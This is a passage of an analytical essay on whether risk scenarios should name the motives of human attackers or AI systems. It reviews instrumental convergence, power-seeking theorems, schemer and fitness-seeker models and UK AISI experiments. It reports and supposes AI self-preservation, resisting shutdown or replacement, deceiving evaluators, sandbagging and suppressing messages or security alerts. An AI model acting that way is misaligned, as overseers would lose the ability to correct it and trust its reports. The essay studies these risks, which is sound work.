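The other assumption fails once nobody can keep the capability away from people. The forum post *Who shapes global risk* suggests that if a future technology were both extremely destructive and easy to obtain, understanding the people who might want to use it could be the only chance of preventing disaster. AI developers give up much of their control when they publish a model's weights. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a company can monitor the use of a model it runs itself, but when a model is openly distributed, investigators have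 to look from outside for signs of misuse.

Withholding a capability from extortionists also withholds it from the hospitals' own security staff, who would want the same help in finding flaws. Whether to deny it to everyone depends partly on how many people would misuse it and how much damage they would do. The argument for leaving motive out is therefore good when someone has already chosen a safeguard and is working out how to build it, but weaker for deciding whether the safeguard is worth having.

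### Whether planners can assume that someone is willing

Planners may not need to know how many people would misuse a tool if they can be confident that someone would. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, which classifies those who might cause existential catastrophes, briefly argues that as technology advances, more kinds of people, even teenagers, gain access to dangerous tools. At that point, only the number of people with access will matter, "not the exact motivations of each one". The unstated premise is that any sufficiently large population includes someone willing to misuse the tools.

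The rarer it is for someone to be willing to cause a certain harm, the more people must have access to a tool before one of them is likely to use it that way. Suppose ten million people have access. If one person in a million would use the tool for that harm, about ten of them are willing. If the rate is one in a billion, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them is willing. To know which rate applies, planners need some idea of why anyone would want that particular harm.

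In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) makes the general case for studying attackers' motives. Torres argues that scholars of existential risk had examined dangerous technologies in detail but had mentioned "psychopaths" or "terrorists" without describing them much further. An existential risk here means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe decline in the quality of life. A tool can cause such a catastrophe only when an agent uses it, deliberately or by mistake, so the danger depends on both.

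Torres imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are peaceful and compassionate. World Y has only one, but its inhabitants are warlike. Someone who counted only the technologies would think X far more dangerous, though Y is more likely to destroy itself. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, concludes that estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't be accurate if they consider only technology.

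The institute announced Torres's paper with another analogy, in which someone is pointing a gun at your head (IEET, 2016). You could study the gun and the speed of its bullets, but to judge your danger you would also want to know the gunman's motives, how unstable he is and what might make him shoot.

The gunman analogy is persuasive partly because there is one gunman and he is already in the room. A developer about to release a model can't investigate each of the millions of strangers who might use it. Even with the gunman, if you could take the gun away, you would do that first and ask about his motives later. The analogy therefore supports learning about motives only where taking away the tool is impossible or would have too many drawbacks, which is a narrower conclusion than Torres wants.

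Torres casts more doubt on the assumption of willingness when discussing who would want the very worst outcomes. To cause human extinction deliberately, someone would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Some religious movements have sought mass killing and others mass suicide, but Torres finds no notable group that has combined the two. So planners cannot assume that at least one person with access to a suitable tool wants extinction.

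Scenarios about smaller harms can usually leave out a human attacker's motive, because people are known to attempt such harms. People commit extortion every day. Some have also been willing to kill more than 50 others, enough to reach the threshold for catastrophic risk in the California and New York laws. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people. At Columbine High School in 1999, the two attackers killed thirteen, but they had also planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. These laws can therefore leave motive out of their thresholds without assuming anything unlikely.

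Two of Torres's other points weaken the case for studying motives. First, if technology lets a single person destroy the world, extremely rare individuals will matter, and planners will have little history from which to learn their reasons. Torres thinks this makes the rare cases more worth studying, but it also makes them harder to study. Second, far more people might cause an existential catastrophe by accident than on purpose. If even a small percentage of the world's population had home biology laboratories, someone might release a pathogen without wishing anyone harm, and a scenario about such an accident doesn't need a hostile motive.

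Torres (2023) revises the framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* by separating people's aims from their motives. The possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. Torres regards aims as largely independent of motives, as two cases from the earlier paper illustrate. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", both opposed industrial civilisation for the sake of nature. But Lee wanted people to stop having children, which would eventually end the species, while Kaczynski wanted to destroy the technological basis of society, with or without violence. The aim may therefore be more informative than the motive for planners who want to know whether anyone is willing to cause a particular harm.

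### How a named motive can mislead planners

Naming an attacker's motive might do more harm than good, even when the motive matters. Adding a motive makes a scenario more specific and therefore less probable, but it may also make the scenario more convincing. Planners who judge scenarios by how convincing they are will then give this one too much weight and neglect the alternatives.

The first premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the hospitals have a 1% chance of a serious attack next year, and that 30% of such attacks would be for ransom. The probability of an attack for ransom is

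P(attack and ransom) = P(attack) × P(ransom, given an attack) = 1% × 30% = 0.3%.

Adding a motive to the scenario doesn't change the danger to the hospitals, but the scenario then covers less of it. A second scenario about ideology, at 25% of cases, adds 0.25%, and a third about grievance, at 20%, adds 0.2%, which brings the total for all three to 0.75%. The total returns to 1% only if the list covers every case, for instance with a final entry for all other motives. Adding the figures also requires that the categories don't overlap, so an attacker who wants both money and revenge must count only once.

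In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people respect this arithmetic. They studied the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, 171 students at the University of British Columbia read about Mr P., the mild-mannered but secretive owner of an import-export company. He had been convicted of smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium, and was again under police investigation. The students ranked four possible findings of the investigation from most to least probable. Three were the same for everyone: that Mr P. was a child molester, a drug addict, or involved in espionage and the sale of secret documents. For 86 students, the fourth was that he had killed one of his employees. The other 85 saw the same finding with a motive added: "to prevent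 him from talking to the police".

The statement that Mr P. killed an employee for a particular motive cannot be more probable than the statement that he killed an employee, because he might have had some other reason. Yet students who saw the motive gave the killing a mean rank of 2.90, against 3.17 from those who didn't, where 1 was the most probable. The difference is small but statistically significant. It is clearer when the killing is compared with the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict. Half the students who saw the motive thought the killing more likely, compared with only 23% of the others. Tversky and Kahneman found in similar problems that adding a motive tends to have this effect when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind at once.

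Experts made the same kind of error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and its average was 0.47%. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiments, explains that each group saw only one version, so the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion.

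These results don't show that the lower estimates were right. The invasion may have reminded forecasters of a real way relations could break down, and the motive may have reminded students that a smuggler under investigation has a reason to silence witnesses. If so, part of the error was made by people who read the shorter version and underestimated the risk because they could not see how it might come about. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but warned against relying on them to estimate probabilities.

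They also found that students made the error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because that group is part of the first. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. The rate dropped to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Planners could similarly imagine 100 attacks on hospitals and estimate how many would be for ransom.

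Most details make a scenario less probable, so planners need a way to decide which to include. A researcher who worked on a review of AI catastrophe scenarios by members of Google DeepMind's safety team proposed one in an online discussion. A critic had objected that a popular scenario, in which an AI system deceives people to gain power, contained unnecessary assumptions. The researcher replied that the scenario with the fewest assumptions is simply "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone prevent it. On this view, a detail should keep much of the probability and also suggest a way to attack the problem, and the researcher thought explicit deception did both. They put the odds that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve deception at about 20 to 1, so including it kept roughly 95% of the probability.

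In the hospital scenario, ransom would do well on the second part of the test because it suggests a remedy, which is to make payments harder. It would do badly on the first because even a perfect remedy would leave 70% of the attacks. "The attackers intend harm" covers almost every deliberate attack but suggests no remedy. There may be no single motive that passes both parts. A short list of motives might, if planners keep the entry for all other motives.

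Stating an attacker's motive may also harm innocent people. A scenario that attributes an attack to a religious or political movement may cast suspicion on everyone who shares its beliefs, most of whom will never attack anyone. Torres notes that environmental movements have been overwhelmingly peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. In *Attack Timelines*, the homeland-security planners warned readers not to associate one type of attack with one type of group, and explained that they had varied the groups in the *National Planning Scenarios* to illustrate the range of capabilities and motivations that might exist. They were presumably worried that other planners might watch the wrong people, but the same precaution reduces stigma. This objection applies mainly to motives that identify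 a community. A scenario about debt, revenge or extortion can state the motive without casting suspicion on any religion or movement.

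## Reasons to leave an AI's motive out

Many scenarios leave out an AI system's motive, even though naming it would not cast suspicion on any religion or movement. Scenario writers can give two main reasons. One is that almost any goal would lead a capable system to the same dangerous actions, so the specific goal hardly matters. The other is that nobody knows which goals training will produce.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

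The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the main argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then no longer play chess. It will also seek more energy, matter and time, because these help with almost all goals, and it will guard its goal against change. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books, after which the agent would work against everything it had wanted before.

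The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake), even counting grains of sand. If so, one can't infer what a system wants from how intelligent it is, but its behaviour may still be partly predictable. If designers can reliably give it a goal, one can make predictions from their plans, and software copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Otherwise, one can consider what would help with a wide range of goals, which Bostrom lists as survival, an unchanged final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

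The case for leaving the motive out then has four steps:

1. An advanced AI system will have some final goal that reaches into the future.
2. For most such goals, survival, an unchanged goal and more resources make success more likely.
3. A capable system will see this and act on it, even at people's expense.
4. A scenario can therefore predict that the system will seek power without naming its goal.

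Bostrom adds a warning for anyone who wants to write such a scenario. They can use the thesis to predict that the agent will pursue these means, but not how it will do so, because a superintelligence might find methods that nobody else would think of.

### Finishing a task and staying in existence

The chess robot illustrates two predictions that are easy to confuse. The narrow one is that an agent will resist interruption of its current task, and the general one is that it will try to survive whatever its task is. The example fits both, because there is always another game to play. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He wrote only that a player who wants to play good chess should try to stay switched on, which, strictly, supports the narrow prediction.

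Suppose that administrators have told the hospital agent to cut computing costs by a third. The two versions agree about a shutdown halfway through and disagree about the other cases:

| What happens | Narrow version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators switch the agent off halfway through the cuts | It resists | It resists |
| They switch it off after costs have fallen by a third | It complies | It resists |
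| They replace it halfway with a system that will finish the cuts | It complies | It resists |
| It could copy itself to an outside server, which would not reduce costs | It ignores the chance | It copies itself |

Bostrom's position lies between them. He argues that an agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal "extends some way into the future", but he thinks software agents may care little about surviving as one particular copy if something else keeps pursuing the goal. He would not expect the agent to resist a successor that shared its aims.

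He also argues that a limited task can still produce unlimited ambitions. An agent told to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. It would do this only if checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action would serve it better, which seems unlikely on a hospital's servers.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, had earlier stated the condition more exactly. His argument appears in *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of AI catastrophe scenarios by members of DeepMind's safety team. Shah imagines a program that lists possible plans, predicts their consequences, scores them and carries out the best. If the score is the number of paperclips, printing nonsense forever adds almost none. Ordering paperclips with the designers' money adds a million before they notice. Secretly breaking into other data centres,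 until nobody can switch the program off, adds an astronomical number, so the program carries out that plan. Shah considers such a program dangerous when its measure of success differs greatly from what people value and is also "resource-unbounded", meaning far more resources would allow a far better score.

A scenario writer who predicts an agent's general behaviour without naming its goal should still say whether that goal has a limit, like "cut costs by a third", or is open-ended, like "earn as much money as possible".

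### Whether AI systems have stable, long-range goals

Omohundro establishes the first step partly by definition, since he calls a system intelligent only if it is trying to accomplish some goal. The systems that companies build may not fit this definition, but he expects that they eventually will, based on an argument from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can use up resources and gain nothing. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it may drive in circles forever. Omohundro argues that a system that can rewrite itself will remove such weaknesses and end up pursuing one consistent set of preferences.

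Bostrom accepts much less of the argument that AI systems will make their beliefs consistent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all, and may save effort by leaving some alone. How consistent a system becomes would then depend on its surroundings.

A highly capable AI system might also have different goals in different contexts. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) compares such systems to a company that pursues profit but would turn to disaster relief if people outside its doors were begging for help. The company isn't balancing the two aims, because then it would already be giving some of its profits to relief work elsewhere. Kokotajlo adds that an agent's goals may be stable only in familiar circumstances, much as friends with the same values disagree in their first philosophy class. This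 makes it hard for scenario writers to specify a motive, because catastrophes tend to happen in unfamiliar circumstances.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the model does. Anthropic is less sure whether later training also gives the model goals of its own, beyond those of the character. If the Assistant's traits do explain most of the model's behaviour, the model's attitude to shutdown will depend on those traits, which the convergence argument leaves out.

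*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, the first step is hard to test, but so is any scenario that states an AI's goal.

### What "most goals" says about trained systems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the phrase "most goals" a mathematical meaning. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model and criticises it. An agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward *R*(*s*) in each state *s*. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

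Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from that state, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent has more power, in this sense, when it can better achieve whatever it might want.

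A small example shows how their main result works. An agent can shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places there. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in all six possible orders, and suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown is the best outcome in two of the orders, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With nine places in the room, shutdown comes first only one time in ten. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if one choice opens up all the options of another, apart from their labels, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first choice. (The agent must have no other route to either set of options.)

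Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it predicts much about real systems. Reassigning rewards is a mathematical operation and doesn't describe how an agent came to have its values. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, more of the possible reassignments favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he similarly argues that people want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make, while the theorems cover what would happen if designers used no judgement.

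His other objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go, which gives designers an easy remedy, or they would treat all the dreams as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. The easy remedy looks doubtful, since a designer cannot make an agent care which sheep it counts. But the objection to counting states is a good one, because in the small example whoever draws the diagram decides whether shutdown is one outcome or nine.

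Someone who still expects power-seeking has to explain why training would go wrong in a way that produces it. Thorstad agrees that training goes wrong to some extent. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

He replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match what it would do. Kokotajlo also points out that an AI can understand human intentions without adopting them as its goals. A more modest version of Thorstad's objection still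 holds, which is that the theorem gives no probability that a system trained by people with particular aims will avoid shutdown.

### Whether a useful means is worth its cost

Thorstad mainly objects to the third step. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

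Even an agent with no scruples has to consider the risk of failure. Let *p* be the chance that its resistance succeeds, *G* what it would gain and *L* what it would lose if it failed. Resistance is worthwhile only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the hospital agent could save another $2 million by staying in place, but administrators who caught it resisting would reverse $1 million of earlier savings, it should resist only if its chance of success is above one in three. What the agent stands to gain or lose depends on what it wants. An agent that cared only about its own survival would have nothing to lose by trying.

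Bostrom similarly allows that an agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find them worth the effort, and that rivals of similar power complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. His boldest predictions concern a superintelligence with no serious opposition. These predictions become more relevant as systems grow more capable, since *p* rises and trying takes less effort.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI restates the thesis more cautiously. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Carlsmith applies it only to systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, understand how power works and already pursue problematic objectives. He expects such systems to seek power "in general and by default". He gives a separate probability to the claim that they would go as far as disempowering humanity. He multiplied the probabilities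 of all six claims in his argument to get about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070, and treated that as a lower bound.

Keeping the claims apart answers part of Thorstad's complaint, because Carlsmith doesn't infer catastrophe from usefulness alone. But Thorstad also asks how badly misaligned the system has to be. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to disempower anyone. The argument works only if the AI cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares about something else so much that it outweighs everything. Either condition describes part of a motive, so a writer can leave out whether the AI wants paperclips or digits of pi but still has to say how much harm it would accept to get them.

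### A forecast of AI goals

The second reason for vagueness is that writers don't know what an AI's motive would be. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to choose goals for the fictional systems in *AI 2027*, their story of how AI development might go. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the co-authors, puts the probability of the story's particular goal at "maybe 10% or 20%" and adds that any single goal will be unlikely. As with a human attacker, each added detail makes the scenario less probable.

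"AI 2027" specifies a goal anyway, and the alternatives were published too. Kokotajlo describes six kinds of goal that the AI system Agent-3 might have. It might follow its written specification, or what its developers intended. It might follow a distorted version of either, for instance by counting a misleading but literally true statement as honest. It might seek whatever its training process rewards. It might pursue a proxy, something that was only correlated with reward in training; an AI trained on video games might be distracted by any score counter. Or it might have picked up some other goal, perhaps from science fiction about AI.

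Three of the authors, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, estimated the chance that each kind would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
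| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Several kinds of goal can feature at once, so the columns add up to 260%, 250% and 250%, which means each author expects two or three kinds on average. They agree much less about which ones. Kokotajlo gives reward ten times the probability that Larsen does. All three think it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 has different goals in different circumstances.

Three collaborators guessed these numbers for an imaginary system, and they call themselves extremely uncertain. The phrase "feature prominently" is also so vague that later evidence might not settle who was right. The list of candidate motives is more useful than the numbers because the motives lead to different predictions. For example, if developers offered a large reward for something the specification plainly forbids, a system that sought reward should do it, but one that followed the specification should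 refuse.

The forecast also describes a path to power-seeking that doesn't depend on the convergence argument. At first, an AI might gather resources because they help it be helpful. Working out this reason every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit, and the AI would then seek resources as a final goal.

### Motives that training selects for

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the training process. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system lead to rewarded behaviour, so we should expect motives that lead a system to act in ways that preserve those motives. To judge a candidate motive, they draw a causal diagram and ask whether a system with that motive would do what gets it rewarded and deployed.

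Consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. An agent that wants to write correct code will fail the faulty tests, so it earns less than one that wants to pass every test. The motive that the developers intended is at a disadvantage. Three other kinds do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the system behaves once deployed. They will probably go on doing whatever is rewarded.
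- Schemers want something that lies beyond deployment, such as paperclips in the distant future, and behave well in training as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, each active in some contexts. What they do in new situations depends on the collection.

The convergence argument fits only the schemers well. Mallen and Shlegeris expect them to seek long-term power because it is useful for almost any long-term goal, so a writer can leave a schemer's final goal unnamed. The same prediction doesn't apply to an agent that wants a high score on today's task. A scenario could therefore specify the kind of motive without naming the final goal.

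The model helps less in deciding which kind to expect, since all three do equally well in its simplest form. Mallen and Shlegeris use other considerations to break the tie. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers, although Thorstad distrusts this sort of counting. But schemers have to reason about why good behaviour serves their distant aims, and training may favour systems that skip this step. Training also selects imperfectly. Many current models probably never try, and so never learn, some of the tricks that would earn them more reward.

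Developers' tests may also fail to reveal an AI's motive. A test that offers reward for obvious misconduct should expose a system that wants reward, but a competent schemer would refuse the reward in order to be deployed.

An AI's motives may change during a scenario, so a description that is correct at the start might be wrong by the end. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits an important influence on an AI's motives, which is the AI's own reflection. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise warns that an AI may begin deployment with selfish, unambitious motives and develop longer-term ones later.

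### Scenarios that do not explain how the AI came about

A scenario can name the kind of motive an AI has without explaining how the AI acquired it. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by DeepMind researchers, judges scenarios by how well they help people think of alignment research projects and choose among them. It faults Carlsmith's report for lacking a "development model", an account of how anyone came to build such a system, and says that without one it was "hard to come up with concrete research questions". By this standard, researchers need to know whether the hospital agent's resistance to being replaced came from its instructions, its rewards or the text it learned from.

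The reviewers found a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra more useful. A company trains a model called Alex to predict text, then improves it with human feedback on varied tasks. Alex learns that it is a model in training, works out what its evaluators look for, and earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Researchers could work on each stage, for example by improving the feedback or training Alex specifically not to take control from people.

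Yet the reviewers thought that even this scenario might contain unnecessary detail. Any training method that produced a competent, creative planner would create a similar threat, so the specific method may not matter. They praised Shah's account of the paperclip program for leaving out such details, but then complained that without them it was harder to judge how likely the threat was with current technology.

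## Whether an AI's stated goal changes its behaviour in tests

Experiments can help answer whether a scenario should name an AI's goal, because testers can run the same test with and without the goal. Many early tests of misaligned behaviour didn't make this comparison, so they could show that a model misbehaved but not that its goal contributed.

### Missing comparisons and menacing stories

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. Her trainers didn't calculate how often such a pair would occur by chance. Enthusiasm for the research ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace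 recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, see similar weaknesses in tests for scheming. In one experiment, a model gave more wrong answers to dangerous questions when researchers told it to answer wrongly than when they told it to answer correctly. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the experiment couldn't rule out that the model was just following instructions. Other researchers counted how often models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves that might confuse the opponent, so a model could meet it just by playing badly.

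A frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. The models that disabled a shutdown mechanism during maths problems seemed to be protecting themselves, but the behaviour came from confusion over which of two instructions took priority. Summerfield and colleagues imagine the same kind of conflict in a model that is told to recommend dessert A but also told that dessert B is better. The model sometimes recommends A and sometimes B. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, but they consider it formally equivalent to many findings about scheming.

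The dessert example doesn't make the shutdown result harmless, because the model still ignored an order to shut down, whatever the reason. But testers should run both versions before attributing the behaviour to self-preservation. If the model is at least as consistent about shutdown as about dessert, the threat to its existence probably doesn't explain the behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model capable of scheming poses a risk even if it is not inclined to scheme, but they think the risk is of a different order, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring about misalignment but not about misuse, because the person giving the instructions may be an attacker.

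### Twelve factors, varied independently

Another team at UK AISI set out to make the missing comparisons. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 628,653 runs across 11 simulated workplaces ("environments"). They registered their questions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the best-looking result.

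The researchers measured unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI takes on its own against norms or human intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because the acts often fit innocent explanations too, and many are fairly mild. For example, an assistant that selects Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. A spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system, and a personal assistant can fail to send an email its user asked for. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the act.

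The team varied twelve factors independently of one another:

| Type | Factor | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the AI had a stated goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario had aims that conflicted with the AI's |
| Strategic | Threat | Whether the AI faced replacement, a lesser threat or none |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether someone would review the AI's actions |
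| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people could supposedly read the AI's reasoning |
| Non-strategic | Instruction on misalignment | Anything from encouragement to think freely to a list of forbidden acts |
| Non-strategic | Instruction on independence | Anything from "solve problems on your own" to "defer to humans" |
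| Non-strategic | Instruction on reasoning | How the AI should think about its task |
| Non-strategic | Filler | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Non-strategic | Date | The day on which the scenario takes place |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The label that marks off the AI's reasoning |

The team put the goal instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. The eight possible goals included American interests, ethics and business results. To create a conflict, the team added material such as several long Slack messages about a change in company strategy that went against the goal.

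A factor counts as strategic if it affects whether an unsanctioned act would be a sensible means to an end, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. For instance, a conflict gives the AI a reason to act against people, and oversight makes doing so riskier. The date isn't strategic because it affects neither the AI's reasons nor the risk. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the classification is a judgement call.

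### How to read an odds ratio

To separate the effects of the factors, the team used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The equation is

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂))).

Here *b* sets the starting level for one model in one environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. The odds of an act are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this equation they equal exp(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂), so each factor multiplies the odds. If turning on a goal conflict raises its *c* by 0.69, the odds double (an odds ratio of 2), because exp(0.69) is about 2.

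Suppose a model commits the act in 5% of runs. The odds are 5 to 95, and doubling them gives 10 to 95, or about 10%. If the model starts at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or 67%. A model that starts at 96% rises only to 98%. These effects differ greatly in percentage points, but the equation treats them as equal. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because they consider a rise from 1% to 5% much more important than one from 50% to 54%.

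### Which factors changed behaviour

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports that the goal instruction and the goal conflict were the most influential strategic factors. Each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. An effect of that size would raise a 5% rate to about 7%, or a 50% rate to 60%, which would be noticeable over thousands of runs but not in a handful.

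The direction of the effect was more impressive than its size. The team fitted the equation separately to all 253 combinations of model and environment. Where a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. That figure leaves out the combinations with no clear effect. GPT-5, for example, did nothing unsanctioned in ten of the eleven environments, so goals had no effect on its behaviour there.

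Threats had less consistent effects than goals did, and so did claims about whether anyone could read the model's reasoning. The effects of oversight were even less consistent. But two of the non-strategic factors were about as influential as the goals. Models behaved better when their instructions told them not to do things people would disapprove of, or to consult people when in doubt.

Perhaps the most revealing factor is whether a harmful act would achieve its aim. In some runs, an assistant could withhold an email, but the sender was due to meet the recipient later that day and could pass on the information in person. An agent that cared about the outcome would have little reason to withhold the email. Similarly, a hospital agent trying to preserve itself should leave the records system alone if it would be replaced regardless. But whether the act would work made little difference to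 the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences.

The team gives two reasons for caution. The models may not have understood which acts would work, and the clues about this were often subtle, whereas the conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs. The team also checked whether an act's efficacy mattered more when the model had a stated goal, as it should if the model was pursuing that goal. They found no significant effect, but interactions of this kind are hard to detect.

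### What "about half" means

To compare the two types of factor, the team fitted the equation four times: with the strategic factors only, with the non-strategic factors only, with all twelve and with none. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 points when the equation has no other factors, and 50 when it already has the non-strategic ones. The average is 55, so their share of the 100-point improvement is 55%.

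Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation in behaviour that the twelve factors could explain, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. The team left six of the 23 models out of this comparison because the data were inconclusive. UK AISI describes the result as roughly half of "all changes in behaviour", which is broader than what was measured. In a check on a few combinations of model and environment, even an equation with extra factors captured only about half of the predictable variation, on average.

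The share also depends on which factors the team included. If they had added another forceful instruction to behave well, the strategic share would probably have fallen, even though the models would be no less strategic. The finding still shows that an AI's behaviour depends on the reasons a scenario gives it for acting, and about as much on other details.

Järviniemi and colleagues also divided the models into four groups by capability. They found no clear trend across the groups in how much strategic factors mattered overall, although the more capable groups seemed more sensitive to goal conflict.

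### Goal conflict and the Claude 4.5 models

Goal conflict had its largest effects on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the newest Claude models in the study. Much of the effect came from one environment, in which a company is about to buy AI chips. A senior employee, Marcus, asks his AI assistant to send an email opposing the choice of supplier before a colleague places the order the next morning. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned behaviour. With a goal conflict, Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 59%, whereas the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict.

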